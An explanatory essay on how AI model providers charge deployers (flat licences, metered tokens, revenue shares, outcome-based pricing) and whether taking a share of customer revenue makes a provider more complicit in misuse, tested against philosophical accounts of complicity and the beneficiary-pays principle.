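# Revenue sharing and the responsibility of AI model providers for how their customers use the models

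## How do AI model providers earn money from applications built on their models?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and sell access to other businesses, which build applications on them. A photo editor or customer-service agent with its own brand may run on a model that another company trained. The model company often earns more as such applications grow, and since January 2026 OpenAI's executives have said openly that they want a share of what some customers earn. This raises the ethical and legal question of whether taking a share of a customer's income gives an AI company a stronger duty to police how people use its model.

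The supply chain has three main positions. A *provider* develops a model and sells or licenses access to it. A *deployer* builds an application on that model and offers it to others. The *end user* uses the application. The model usually stays on the provider's or a cloud company's machines, and the deployer's software sends requests and receives answers through an interface called an API. One company can be both a provider and a deployer. OpenAI, for example, provides models to other businesses and also offers its own application, ChatGPT, directly to the public.

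A *duty to police* means a duty to screen customers, watch for misuse, act on reports and cut off customers who persist. Providers already do some of this. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, reroutes many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and asks security teams and life-science researchers who want looser limits to apply for verification. Anthropic sells the model covered by these terms at a fixed price per unit of use, so it does this policing without a share in customers' revenue. Whether taking a share would oblige a provider to do more remains an open question.

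"Responsibility" here can be moral or legal. Moral responsibility concerns what a provider owes to the people its model may harm and what others may fairly blame it for, whatever a court would decide. *Complicity* is the philosophers' term for moral responsibility for taking part in a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Direct legal liability is for a provider's own wrong, such as a false promise to customers about its safety checks. *Secondary liability* is legal liability for someone else's wrong. Its two main forms are *contributory liability*, for helping or inducing the wrong with the required knowledge or intent, and *vicarious liability*, which is based on the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer. A provider might behave badly without owing anyone damages, and a legislature might make a provider pay for harms that few people would blame it for.

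Money is also only one connection between a provider and a deployer. The provider may know what the deployer is doing and have the power to stop it, whatever it charges. When OpenAI opened an image model to developers in 2025, for example, it kept all inputs and outputs under its usage policies while letting developers choose a less restrictive filter, and it charged by the token throughout. A fair test of the effect of payment terms would compare two providers with the same information and the same power to suspend an account, whose contracts differ only in how they are paid.

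In an invented example, a photo app earns $100,000 a month by selling 500,000 AI-generated images at 20 cents each. Of those images, 40,000 (8 percent) are sexual images of real people who never consented. The provider that runs the image model could charge the app a flat $15,000 a month, 3 cents an image, or 15 percent of the app's revenue, and would receive $15,000 in each case. The provider's income would differ between these contracts if use, sales or prices changed. The contracts also differ in how much of that income depends on the abuse.

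### The ways of charging

Providers have at least eight ways of getting paid, or forgoing payment, for applications that other people build. For each, the table shows whether, in the short run, the provider's income rises with use of the model, with the deployer's sales, and with a particular harmful use.

| Arrangement | Rises with use? | Rises with the deployer's sales? | Rises with a particular harmful use? | Status in late 2026 |
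|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat licence: a fixed fee for a period | No | No | No | In use |
| Metered pricing: a charge per token, image or minute | Yes | Only if sales bring more use | Yes, at the ordinary rate | In use; the normal basis of API sales |
| Committed spending: a promised minimum | Only above the minimum | Only if sales push use above the minimum | Only above the minimum | In use |
| Marketplace commission: a cloud company resells the model and keeps a cut | Yes, less the cut | Only if sales bring more use | Yes, less the cut | In use |
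| Revenue share: a percentage of what the deployer earns | Only if use brings sales | Yes | Yes, in proportion to what the abuser pays | OpenAI has proposed it; no confirmed deal |
| Outcome-based pricing: a payment for an agreed result | Only with successful use | Only if the result is a sale | Yes, if it counts as the agreed result | In limited use |
| Equity: part ownership of the deployer | Indirectly | Indirectly, through profit and growth | Indirectly, and exposure can reverse the gain | In use, though clean examples are scarce |
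| Free weights: anyone may download and run the model | No | No | No | In use |

One example of a *flat licence* comes from drug research. The venture capital firm DCVC describes a five-year agreement, worth more than $50 million, between the pharmaceutical company GSK and Noetik, which builds models of living cells. GSK pays upfront and annual fees for access to the models, which it will use in work on lung and colorectal cancer. On those terms, Noetik's fees do not depend on how often GSK's scientists run the models or how well any resulting medicine sells.

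The "no" answers hold only until the contract is renewed. A deployer that has grown fast, for good reasons or bad ones, can afford a higher fee the next year, and a provider that sees the growth will presumably ask for one. Flat fees also suit a provider less well when use is heavy, because each request uses computing time. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI ended a pilot that had let US government agencies use its models for $1 a year and switched to usage-based pricing at half the standard rate, with no licence fee, according to 金融界's *OpenAI结束每年1美元政府试点 转用量定价联邦雇员享五折* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on a statement by the US General Services Administration. The agency counted 3.5 million federal employees who had used ChatGPT during the pilot. OpenAI's income from these users now rises with each request, which it did not do under the $1 fee.

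*Metered pricing* is the standard way to sell API access. Providers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that is often part of a word, with separate rates for input and output. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in November 2026, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic charges the same $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. At those rates, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs the deployer 3.6 cents, of which 1.6 cents is for input and 2 cents is for output. The deployer owes this amount regardless of what it charges its own customers.

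Providers also charge for images and speech by usage. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for its current image models and 5 cents a minute for live voice conversation. For an older image model, OpenAI's *GPT Image 1* lists prices of 1.1 cents for a low-quality square image and 4.2 cents for a medium-quality one, so the photo app's 3 cents is in a realistic range.

Providers charge by usage even in the fields where profit sharing has been discussed most. OpenAI offers approved customers GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, at $20 and $100. A laboratory that pays list price for Rosalind owes the same amount for the same usage whether or not its work yields a promising compound.

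Large customers often negotiate something between usage-based pricing and a flat fee. In *committed spending*, the deployer promises to spend a minimum amount, typically in return for a discount or guaranteed capacity. OpenAI's *API Pricing* directs companies with larger workloads to its sales team for two products of this general kind, Scale Tier and Reserved Capacity. If the photo app had promised to spend $20,000 a month at 3 cents an image, the commitment would have covered about 667,000 images. The app generated only 500,000, so none of them, abusive or innocent, would have changed what the provider received that month. Each image beyond the minimum would have brought in another 3 cents.

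A deployer can also buy access to a model through another company. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly, through marketplaces, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft bill customers for OpenAI models on their own services, according to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Flagship models*. In such sales, the cloud company keeps part of the customer's payment as a *marketplace commission*. The investment research firm Sacra explains in *OpenAI* that Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's part as an expense, while OpenAI records only what it keeps from certain sales through partners such as Microsoft.

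The cloud company is therefore a fourth party that earns money from the application. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that it kept 20 percent of the photo app's $15,000 metered bill. It would receive $3,000 a month, including $240 from the abusive images, and the provider would receive $12,000, including $960 from those images. This commission is a percentage of the price of the model, not of the app's own revenue. But if a provider ran its own store and kept a percentage of each sale there, as app stores do, its commission would work as a revenue share.

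Large revenue shares already exist in the industry, but the best known is paid by a provider to its backer. OpenAI pays part of its revenue to Microsoft, an early investor that also resells its models. In *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, Muppidi and Holmes put the expected payments through 2030 at as much as $135 billion before a 2026 renegotiation, and the saving at $97 billion. That leaves $38 billion, which is the cap that Sacra reports. If receiving a share of revenue brings a duty to police how the models are used, it is hard to see why that duty would stop at the provider, since the payments Microsoft receives come partly from what OpenAI's own deployers spend. But once OpenAI has paid the full $38 billion, further revenue, whether from good or bad uses, adds nothing to what it owes under the arrangement, although Microsoft would still gain as a shareholder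 and reseller.

A provider can instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the model. Meta did this with its Llama models. The provider earns nothing from a copy on someone else's machine, though it may profit in other ways, for example by selling a hosted version. It also cannot see what the copy does or switch it off. Because the provider gives up direct revenue, knowledge and control together, free weights are a poor test of how much revenue alone matters to its responsibility.

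### OpenAI's plans to share in customers' value

The idea that a general-purpose model company might take a cut of its customers' success drew wide attention on January 18, 2026. That day, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the company's business model in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), an essay on its website. Most of the essay covered what OpenAI already sold: subscriptions for consumers and workplaces, a free tier with advertising and commerce, and usage-based APIs. Friar then predicted that as AI moved into scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created."

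The essay presented this as an extension of OpenAI's existing principle that its income should scale with the value its models deliver. Friar overstated the continuity. She wrote that customers' spending on the API "grows in direct proportion to outcomes delivered," but OpenAI charges for tokens even when a model works for an hour and fails, so a payment that depended on the outcome would be a new kind of contract.

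Friar gave an example on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos that same month. She suggested that in drug discovery, OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology, as the technology news site The Information reported under a headline about OpenAI taking a cut of customers' discoveries. Many readers thought the plan went further than that. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI responded on the social network X. He said Friar had meant licensing or IP-based partnerships in which large organisations had shown interest, and that any such arrangement would be a bespoke agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. Weil wrote of the arrangement, "that's not something we're doing today."

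Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a San Francisco conference on February 3 that OpenAI might cover the cost of its models for a drug company and then "get some royalty" from the discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He added that no such partnerships existed at the time.

In this exchange, OpenAI gives up a certain payment for an uncertain one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project would run up $2 million in model charges and has a 5 percent chance of producing a drug with $4 billion in lifetime sales. A 1 percent royalty would be worth $2 million on average, the same as the model charges. But OpenAI would have a 95 percent chance of receiving nothing and a 5 percent chance of receiving $40 million. This puts OpenAI in the position of an investor, which is how Altman described it.

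Charging a royalty instead of a metered fee would also change which conduct the provider profits from. Metered fees end when the scientists stop using the model, which may be ten years before the drug reaches a pharmacy, but a royalty is still owed when the drug company sells the product. If the company then increased sales by making false claims about safety, the provider's income would rise too, even though its model had played no part in the wrongdoing. This gap doesn't arise with the photo app, which sells each image as the model makes it.

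Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, thought drug companies would not agree to OpenAI's proposal for drug royalties. In *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, Albergotti (2026) argued that clinical trials are the slow and costly part of medicine. Drugs that AI helped to design do better in the first phase, which tests safety, but are no more likely to be approved, so in Albergotti's view a tool for finding candidates cannot command a percentage of the final product. Albergotti compared the offer to giving a novelist a free word processor in return for royalties on the next book.

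That argument may soon be outdated, because it depends on how much AI contributes, which has been changing quickly. Still, the deals that drug companies signed later in 2026 fit it fairly well. Eli Lilly did agree in March to pay an AI company, Insilico Medicine, tiered royalties, $115 million upfront and further payments that could bring the total to $2.75 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026). But Insilico is a drug developer, and Lilly was paying for exclusive worldwide rights to develop and sell potential medicines. A general model provider has no such medicines to license.

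Chai Discovery, a start-up with no drugs of its own, sells drug makers access to its protein-design models and builds custom versions from their data. It reached agreements with six drug makers in nine months, according to a Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026). The usual view in the industry is that software will always earn little compared with owning part of a drug, but Chai's co-founder disputes this. If Chai's co-founder is right, a provider can earn a lot from drug discovery through licence fees alone, and providers also have less reason to seek royalties.

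Chai also comes closest to being an example of *equity*. The company started in OpenAI's offices, 华尔街见闻 reports, and OpenAI is still an investor. Chai is an imperfect example because it trains and licenses its own models, which makes it a provider too. When a provider owns part of a deployer, its gain depends on the value of the whole business, including what buyers of the shares expect of its future. A harmful line of business can raise that value for years, then reduce it by more than it added once the public learns of it. With a revenue share, by contrast, the provider keeps the percentage it has already collected unless a court or a contract requires it to return the money.

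No royalty agreement between OpenAI and a customer has been publicly confirmed since these statements. The most likely candidate was a partnership with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, which OpenAI announced in April 2026 after earlier agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* notes that Friar had suggested taking a portion of drug sales on OpenAI's own podcast in January. The newsletter asked both companies whether the new deal followed that model, and neither replied. Their silence is little evidence either way, since companies seldom publish such terms.

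*Outcome-based pricing* has got further. In July 2026 OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate technology teams would turn their attention to it within 12 months, according to Chang (2026), in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*. By the end of August OpenAI was letting some major customers pay only when the AI completed a task, such as handling a customer-support conversation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. *OpenAI cambia las reglas*, by the technology writer Luis A. (2026), described the arrangement as a trial. Friar spoke of experimenting with prices based on business outcomes at an investors' conference in early September, according to Hu's Reuters report, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*.

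Companies that sell finished AI products have longer experience with outcome-based pricing. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, the software company Intercom charges $0.99 each time its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves a conversation, and set that price when it expected each resolution to cost $1.21 to deliver. They also cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23 percent of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18 percent six months before. These are the prices application companies charge their own customers, and they don't show how those companies pay for the underlying models.

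A fee per result differs from a share of revenue, although Friar's sentence did not distinguish between them. Intercom charges 99 cents whether the conversation saved a $20 subscription or a $2 million account. The fee becomes a revenue share only when the agreed result is a sale and the fee is a percentage of it. Whether the seller profits from a harmful use depends on the definition of success. Suppose a support agent talks customers out of refunds they are owed. The customers give up, the software marks the conversations as resolved, and the seller collects a fee for each one. A better definition would exclude any case the customer later reopened, which would remove some of that income.

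### What abuse adds to the provider's income

The photo app charges the same price for every image, so the 8 percent of images that are abusive bring in 8 percent of its revenue, or $8,000 a month. The provider's 15 percent share of that is $1,200. Under metered pricing, the provider earns 3 cents on each of the 40,000 abusive images, which is also $1,200. If the app stopped producing abusive images and nothing else changed, the provider would lose $1,200 a month under either of these contracts, but nothing under the flat licence.

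A revenue share and a per-image fee earn the provider different amounts from abusive images when abusers pay a different price from other customers. Abusers may well pay more, because an app can sell looser filters as a premium feature and people who want such images have fewer places to get them. Suppose abusers pay three times the ordinary price while the app's total revenue stays at $100,000. The ordinary price must then fall to about 17.2 cents, and the abusive images sell for about 51.7 cents each. The 40,000 abusive images now bring in about $20,700, more than a fifth of the app's revenue, and the provider's 15 percent share of that is about $3,100. The per-image fee still earns the provider $1,200, because the app pays 3 cents for each of the 40,000 images whatever it charges its customers.

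The general rule is short. Let *a* be the fraction of images that are abusive and *k* the price that abusers pay, as a multiple of the ordinary price. The fraction of a revenue share that comes from abuse is

*ka* / (1 − *a* + *ka*),

while the fraction of metered income that comes from abuse is simply *a*. With *a* at 0.08 and *k* at 3, the formula gives 0.24 divided by 1.16, or about 20.7 percent. When *k* is 1 the two fractions are equal.

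*k* is not always above 1. Many apps sell subscriptions, so heavy users pay no more than light ones. Suppose the photo app has 10,000 subscribers at $10 a month, and 400 of them produce all 40,000 abusive images. Those 400 people pay $4,000, and the provider's share is $600. With metered pricing, the provider would collect $1,200 for the same images. A revenue share therefore does not always give the provider the larger stake in abuse, because the provider's income depends on how much users pay rather than how much they use the app.

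These figures measure what the provider would lose if the abuse stopped. Tracing where the provider's money came from can give a different answer. The app pays its bills out of one pool of revenue. With uniform prices, 8 percent of that pool comes from abusers, so one could say that 8 percent of the flat licence fee, again $1,200, is their money, even though the provider would receive the same $15,000 without them. When abusers pay triple, they supply about 20.7 percent of the pool, and by this count about $3,100 of the provider's $15,000 comes from abuse under all three contracts. The choice of contract therefore affects how much the provider would lose by stopping the abuse, but not how much of its money came from abusers. Anyone arguing for a stronger duty has to say which of these two amounts the argument relies on.

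## Does taking a share make a provider complicit in what its customers do?

One argument for a stronger duty relies on the income that a provider would lose if the abuse stopped. It treats this stake as a sign that the provider and the deployer want the same thing. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who knowingly contributes to a wrong and shares its aim is complicit in it.
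2. A provider that takes a percentage of a deployer's revenue has an aim in the deployer's success.
3. So a provider that takes a percentage is complicit in the deployer's wrongs.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about the aim of a wrong, and the second is about the success of a business, which can succeed without doing wrong. The conclusion also leaves out knowledge, which the first premise requires. A better argument would be that a provider shares the aim of the abuse if it knows about it, keeps supplying the app and takes a percentage. Even then, the first premise describes only one way of being complicit. If knowingly contributing is enough, a provider that charges by the image is complicit too, and taking a percentage can at most make a provider's position worse.

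In a hypothetical case, two printers differ only in how they are paid. Each prints brochures for a client that sells holidays. Each client takes in $100,000 a month, of which $10,000 comes from bookings at hotels that do not exist. Both printers know this and keep printing. The fixed-price printer charges $5,000 a month. The percentage printer takes 5 percent of its client's sales, which also comes to $5,000, including $500 from the fake hotels.

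### Three accounts of complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz sets out a "Complicity Principle" that makes people accountable for a wrong that others do if they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*). His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. About 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew took part, and the fires probably killed 35,000 civilians, according to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. The same number would have died if 999 aircraft had flown, so no crew member would have saved anyone by staying at home. Kutz holds them accountable anyway, because each meant to do a part of what they did together. In the chapter *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz extends the principle to many kinds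 of common pursuit, "from conspiracy to contract to employment." The principle does not extend to individual polluters, who do harm together without intending any joint act.

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argued that complicity always involves making a causal difference, and that accomplices make theirs through the main wrongdoer, whom lawyers call the principal. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death, but the hitman is the killer. Help can count even when the principal could have managed without it. For example, a person who lends a burglar tools is an accomplice if the burglar uses them, even if the burglar had another way in. Help that has no effect is only a failed attempt. Gardner also held that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, depending partly on how well placed that person was to stop it. He set aside the question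 of profiting from a wrong after it has happened, so payment has no role in his account.

The third account is in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher. They too require a contribution, but a potential one is enough. They set three minimum conditions: the helper contributes voluntarily and not by accident, knows that the help contributes, and knows that the other person's act is wrong. Culpable ignorance can take the place of knowledge. The helper need not share the wrongdoer's aim. Lepora and Goodin criticise Kutz for blurring the difference between contributing to a project from outside and participating in it from inside. For example, a householder who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop.

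Once a helper meets the minimum conditions, blame becomes a matter of degree. Lepora and Goodin make it depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purposes. Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the relation as

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*),

where *R* is responsibility, *B* is the badness of the wrong, *C* is the contribution and *S* is shared purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an *R* of zero and therefore no blame. A helper with an *S* of zero can still be to blame, through the first term.

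The contribution has several parts. The table lists them with the other factors, and includes an assessment of whether taking a percentage would change each one if the rest of the relationship stayed the same.

| Factor | Question | Does a percentage change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | How bad is the principal's wrong? | No |
| Responsibility | Did the helper act freely, and know or have reason to know about the wrong and the contribution? | No, though sales reports may bring knowledge |
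| Centrality | In how many of the likely ways of doing the wrong is the help indispensable? | No |
| Proximity | How many later choices and chances lie between the help and the wrong? | No |
| Irreversibility | Does the help lock in later steps towards the wrong? | No |
| Timing | Did the help come before or after the wrong? | No |
| Planning role | Did the helper help to make the plan, or only follow it? | Only if the helper takes up such a role |
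| Responsiveness | Does the helper adjust to what the wrongdoer does? | It gives the helper a reason to |
| Shared purpose | How far does the helper want what the wrongdoer wants? | This is the disputed point |

### Does a stake in the sales amount to a shared aim?

Suppose the police warn the public about the fake hotels after the brochures have gone out, and the false bookings stop. The fixed-price printer still receives $5,000 that month, but the percentage printer receives $500 less. Unlike the fixed-price printer, the percentage printer therefore has a reason to hope that everyone ignores the warning, and to that extent the second premise is correct.

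But a person can have a reason to hope for something without hoping for it. Funeral directors earn more in a winter with many deaths, but few of them want one. A person can also hope for something without aiming at it, because an aim guides what a person does. The printer who takes a percentage might find the fraud disgusting, do nothing to promote it, and keep printing out of laziness. That would be a serious failing, but the printer wouldn't share the aim of the fraud.

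In a case from Lepora and Goodin, a woman wants to drug her husband so that he sleeps while she sees her lover, and she pays a doctor a huge sum to prescribe the drugs. The doctor knows the plan but doesn't care whether it works, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription on the way home and had to buy another. Lepora and Goodin say that the doctor is complicit despite sharing no purpose with her.

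The doctor's position resembles that of a provider on metered pricing. If someone using the photo app rejects two images before buying a third, the provider collects its 3 cents three times. A provider with a revenue share earns only from the sale, which brings its interest closer to the deployer's. A provider can have either interest without wanting abuse.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe offered a stricter test of intention. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, reports her view that people who choose an end also intend the means they take to it. The travel company uses fraud as its means of getting $10,000 a month. The percentage printer, though, plans to earn 5 percent of the sales of a company that mostly sells real holidays. The fraud adds to the printer's income, but the plan does not depend on it and would still bring in $4,500 a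 month without it.

The answer changes if the client sells nothing but fake hotels. The percentage printer then earns money only when a customer is deceived, so a printer who knows this and wants the business to succeed wants the fraud to succeed. The same is true of a provider that knowingly takes a share of revenue from an app whose main product is fake nude pictures of real people.

There is no sharp line between these extremes, and the overall proportion of abuse can be the wrong measure. Suppose the photo app sells a premium tier with looser filters, and its contract gives the provider 15 percent of ordinary sales and 30 percent of sales from that tier. A provider that negotiated the higher rate knowing that people mostly used the tier to make sexual images of strangers would have chosen to profit from the abuse. It would share the aim of that part of the business even if 92 percent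 of the app's images were innocent.

A provider's conduct is also better evidence of its aims than how it is paid. If the percentage printer noticed that the fake hotels sold well and suggested brighter photographs for them, the printer would be helping to plan the fraud. A fixed-price printer would be just as much to blame for the same suggestion. A percentage does make such suggestions more likely, and courts sometimes infer intent from a supplier's stake for a similar reason.

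### Blame, duty and motive

The printers have different motives. If each could drop the fake-hotel pages and keep the rest of the work, only the percentage printer would lose money, $500 a month.

The difference shrinks if the client insists that its printer take all the work or none. Refusing the fraudulent pages would then cost either printer the whole $5,000. AI providers face the same problem when the only effective way to stop abuse is to cut off a customer. Closing the photo app's account would cost the provider $15,000 a month whether it charges a flat licence fee, a metered price or a share of revenue. A provider on a fixed fee earns nothing extra from each abusive image, but it still has a financial reason to keep the customer.

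The printers have the same duty to stop, because each knows about the fraud, contributes to it and can stop contributing. The $500 that the percentage printer would give up by stopping neither weakens nor strengthens this duty. Nobody can excuse helping a fraud by pointing to the fraudulent income they would lose. The percentage printer may need more willpower to stop, and other people may have more reason to check that it happens. Benefiting from the fraud might also create a duty to give the $500 back, but that duty would not be based on complicity.

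Whether the two printers differ in blame depends on how each responds to the motive. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* uses a scale from criminal law that runs from purpose, the most culpable state of mind, through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Both printers act with knowledge. The percentage printer becomes more blameworthy if they come to want the fraud to succeed, or if they keep printing the fake pages for the sake of the extra $500. The contract makes this more likely but doesn't prove that it has happened.

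A third printer knows as much as the others and prints the same brochures for free. If complicity depended on payment, this printer would have nothing to answer for, which is hard to believe. The free printer might even be the worst of the three, since someone who prints a fraudster's brochures for nothing may be a relative who wants the scheme to work. But the printer may also do free printing for every new business in town and have no interest in the fraud. Either motive could explain the free work, while an ordinary price at least offers an innocent explanation for the help.

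A provider would be in the free printer's position if it gave the photo app free API access during a trial, received reports of the abuse and did nothing. It would be complicit because it knew about the abuse and kept providing access.

### The photo app under the three accounts

Suppose the photo app's provider has investigated complaints and knows about the abusive images, but keeps serving the app without changes. Suppose also that the app charges one price for every image, so that the provider earns the same $1,200 a month from the abuse under metered pricing as under a revenue share.

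On Lepora and Goodin's account, the provider is complicit under both contracts. In a précis of their book (2017), they list proximity, reversibility and frequency among the ways of grading a contribution, and at least two of these count against the provider. Its machines produce each image when someone asks for it, 40,000 times a month. The provider could refuse any of those requests, whereas an arms maker has no further chance to stop once it has shipped a crate of rifles.

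In an invented example with *R* at 1, *B* at 0.5, *C* at 0.4 and *S* at zero, the provider's blame is 0.2 under either contract. If its revenue share led it to want the abusive sales, and that raised *S* to 0.1, its blame would rise to 0.3. No one can measure these quantities, and the formula is odd if taken literally, because *S* adds the same amount whether the wrong is trivial or terrible. Still, it shows that a revenue share does not affect blame directly, but only by changing what the provider wants, knows or does.

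On Gardner's account, the answer is also the same for both contracts. The people who request the images and the operator of the app that sells them make the wrongful choices, and the provider makes a difference through those choices. One could argue that the provider is more than an accomplice because its machines make the abusive images, but they do so under either contract.

The argument from shared aim has its best chance under Kutz's account. A provider that sells to everyone from a public price list looks like an outside supplier, while one that negotiates a share of revenue, plans new features with the app and reviews its sales each quarter looks more like a partner in a common pursuit. Levine discusses a person who chooses to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people, and thinks this is the shareholder's moral problem even if the shareholder had no reason to know about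 the negligence. The shareholder wants profits, not deaths, so on this reading people can be accountable for wrongs they never aimed at because they chose to join the enterprise that committed them. A provider with a revenue share could then be accountable for the 40,000 images even though it wanted only to sell photo edits.

This reading makes it hard to limit what each participant is accountable for. Lawford-Smith points out that Kutz makes the members of a group accountable for one another's contributions. In Lawford-Smith's example, Manu clears picnickers from a park by shouting, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad, so that his workmates can play rugby. Kutz's principle seems to make the rugby players accountable for Manu's behaviour, which is implausible. On this reading, a revenue share would likewise make the provider accountable for the app's false advertising, and the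 app's developer accountable for whatever the provider did to improve the model they both profit from.

The contrast with metered pricing is also weaker than it first appears. Kutz counts contracts among common pursuits, and a metered sale is a contract. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) argues for expanding Kutz's principle from intentional to knowing participation, which would also make a metered provider accountable if it knew about the abuse. Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility, as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes it, assigns full responsibility by default to everyone causally relevant to a bad outcome, regardless of intention. That would include the cloud company that runs the model, and the form of payment would make no difference.

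Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, offer a more useful way to separate partners from suppliers. They argue that people in a group become answerable for more of what the others do as they share more intentions, influence one another more, and have more common knowledge. A close partnership usually has more of all three than a sale from a price list. But a contract that transfers 15 percent of revenue, with no joint planning and no reports beyond a monthly total, adds little to any of them.

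### If another provider would have supplied the app

The provider might object that refusing to serve the photo app would make no difference, because a competitor would soon sell the app's developer the same images and the same people would suffer.

Gardner discusses this as the arms dealer's defence, and replies that dealers are responsible for their own deals even if those deals replace similar ones that competitors would have made. Dealers cannot offset their deals against the ones they prevented unless they sold the weapons in order to prevent those other sales, and few arms dealers have that reason.

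Some AI providers might. Suppose a competitor's looser filters would let the app produce 60,000 abusive images a month instead of 40,000. A provider that stays to prevent the extra 20,000 can offer that as a justification, though it would still have to explain why it doesn't block more of the remaining 40,000. It can't offer the same justification if it stays for the $15,000, even if the effect is the same. The two motives can be hard to tell apart because, as Lepora and Goodin observe, a person may have several purposes for one act. One practical test, which works for metered pricing as well as for a revenue share, is whether the provider accepts new filters that reduce its income.

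Kutz (2007) rejects the objection more directly, arguing in *Causeless complicity* that accomplices need not make any difference to the crime. In a New Zealand case, a man named Larkin overheard people at a party planning to break into a liquor store. He went to stand watch outside without telling them, and ran when someone else shouted that the police were coming. The appeal court found that he had arrived too late to be an accomplice. Kutz argues that if Larkin had come earlier, standing watch would have made him one, even if it had no effect on the burglary. Kutz also thinks that Gardner's way of counting is not enough to show that someone contributed to a crime. Someone who gives a murderer a red shirt to replace a green one has removed a murder in green and added a murder in red, but has contributed nothing to the killing.

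This dispute would matter for a backup provider, but not for the photo app's main provider, whose model made the images. Suppose the app pays a second provider $1,000 a month to be ready in case the first one fails, and the first never does. The backup provider knows about the abuse and receives money from the app, but its model never makes an image for the app. Gardner would presumably call this at most a failed attempt to help. Kutz could call the backup provider complicit if it meant to take part. Lepora and Goodin would compare it to a second assassin who waits in case the first one's gun jams, and would call its contribution potential but real.

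Lepora and Goodin also give the objection some weight through centrality, which they judge by what the helper could expect at the time. They weight each way the wrong might happen by its probability, then work out the fraction in which the help is indispensable. If the provider's model is indispensable in cases with a combined probability of 20 percent, its centrality is 0.2, compared with 1 for a provider that the app could never replace. Low centrality (*C*) reduces the first part of the formula but leaves the second part, *R* × *S*, unchanged, so being replaceable does more to excuse an indifferent supplier than one that wants the abusive sales.

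A provider can seldom be sure that a competitor would serve a customer it turns away, and Gardner accepts that the risk that one's help will make the difference supports a general rule against helping. How replaceable a provider is also depends on its competitors' policies. If four of the five companies able to serve the photo app refused to do so, the fifth could no longer say that the abuse would happen without it.

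## Does benefiting from a wrong create a duty by itself?

A person can profit from a wrong without taking part in it. Some philosophers think such a person still owes something to the victims, a view they call the *beneficiary pays principle*. If they are right, the money a provider earns from abuse could create a duty separate from any that comes from supplying the model.

The provider might have to give up the gain (which lawyers call *disgorgement*), compensate victims for losses larger than its gain, or prevent further wrongs, which matters most for policing. An argument for one of these duties may not support the other two. The photo app's provider is a poor test case because it makes the abusive images as well as profiting from them. Philosophers therefore use stories about people who gain from a wrong without contributing to it.

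### Giving up the gain

In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Daniel Butt imagines four farmers on an island who each need 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. One works all day and grows 700 kilos. The other three work five hours a day and grow 200 kilos each. One of these three secretly tries to divert an underground river towards her own land, but she botches it, so her crop and a neighbour's fail while the third, who knew nothing about the plan, harvests 400 kilos. The culprit then dies, and the neighbour will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos. The hard worker can spare more, but Butt thinks the farmer who harvested 400 kilos should provide the food, because her extra 200 kilos came from the act that ruined the neighbour.

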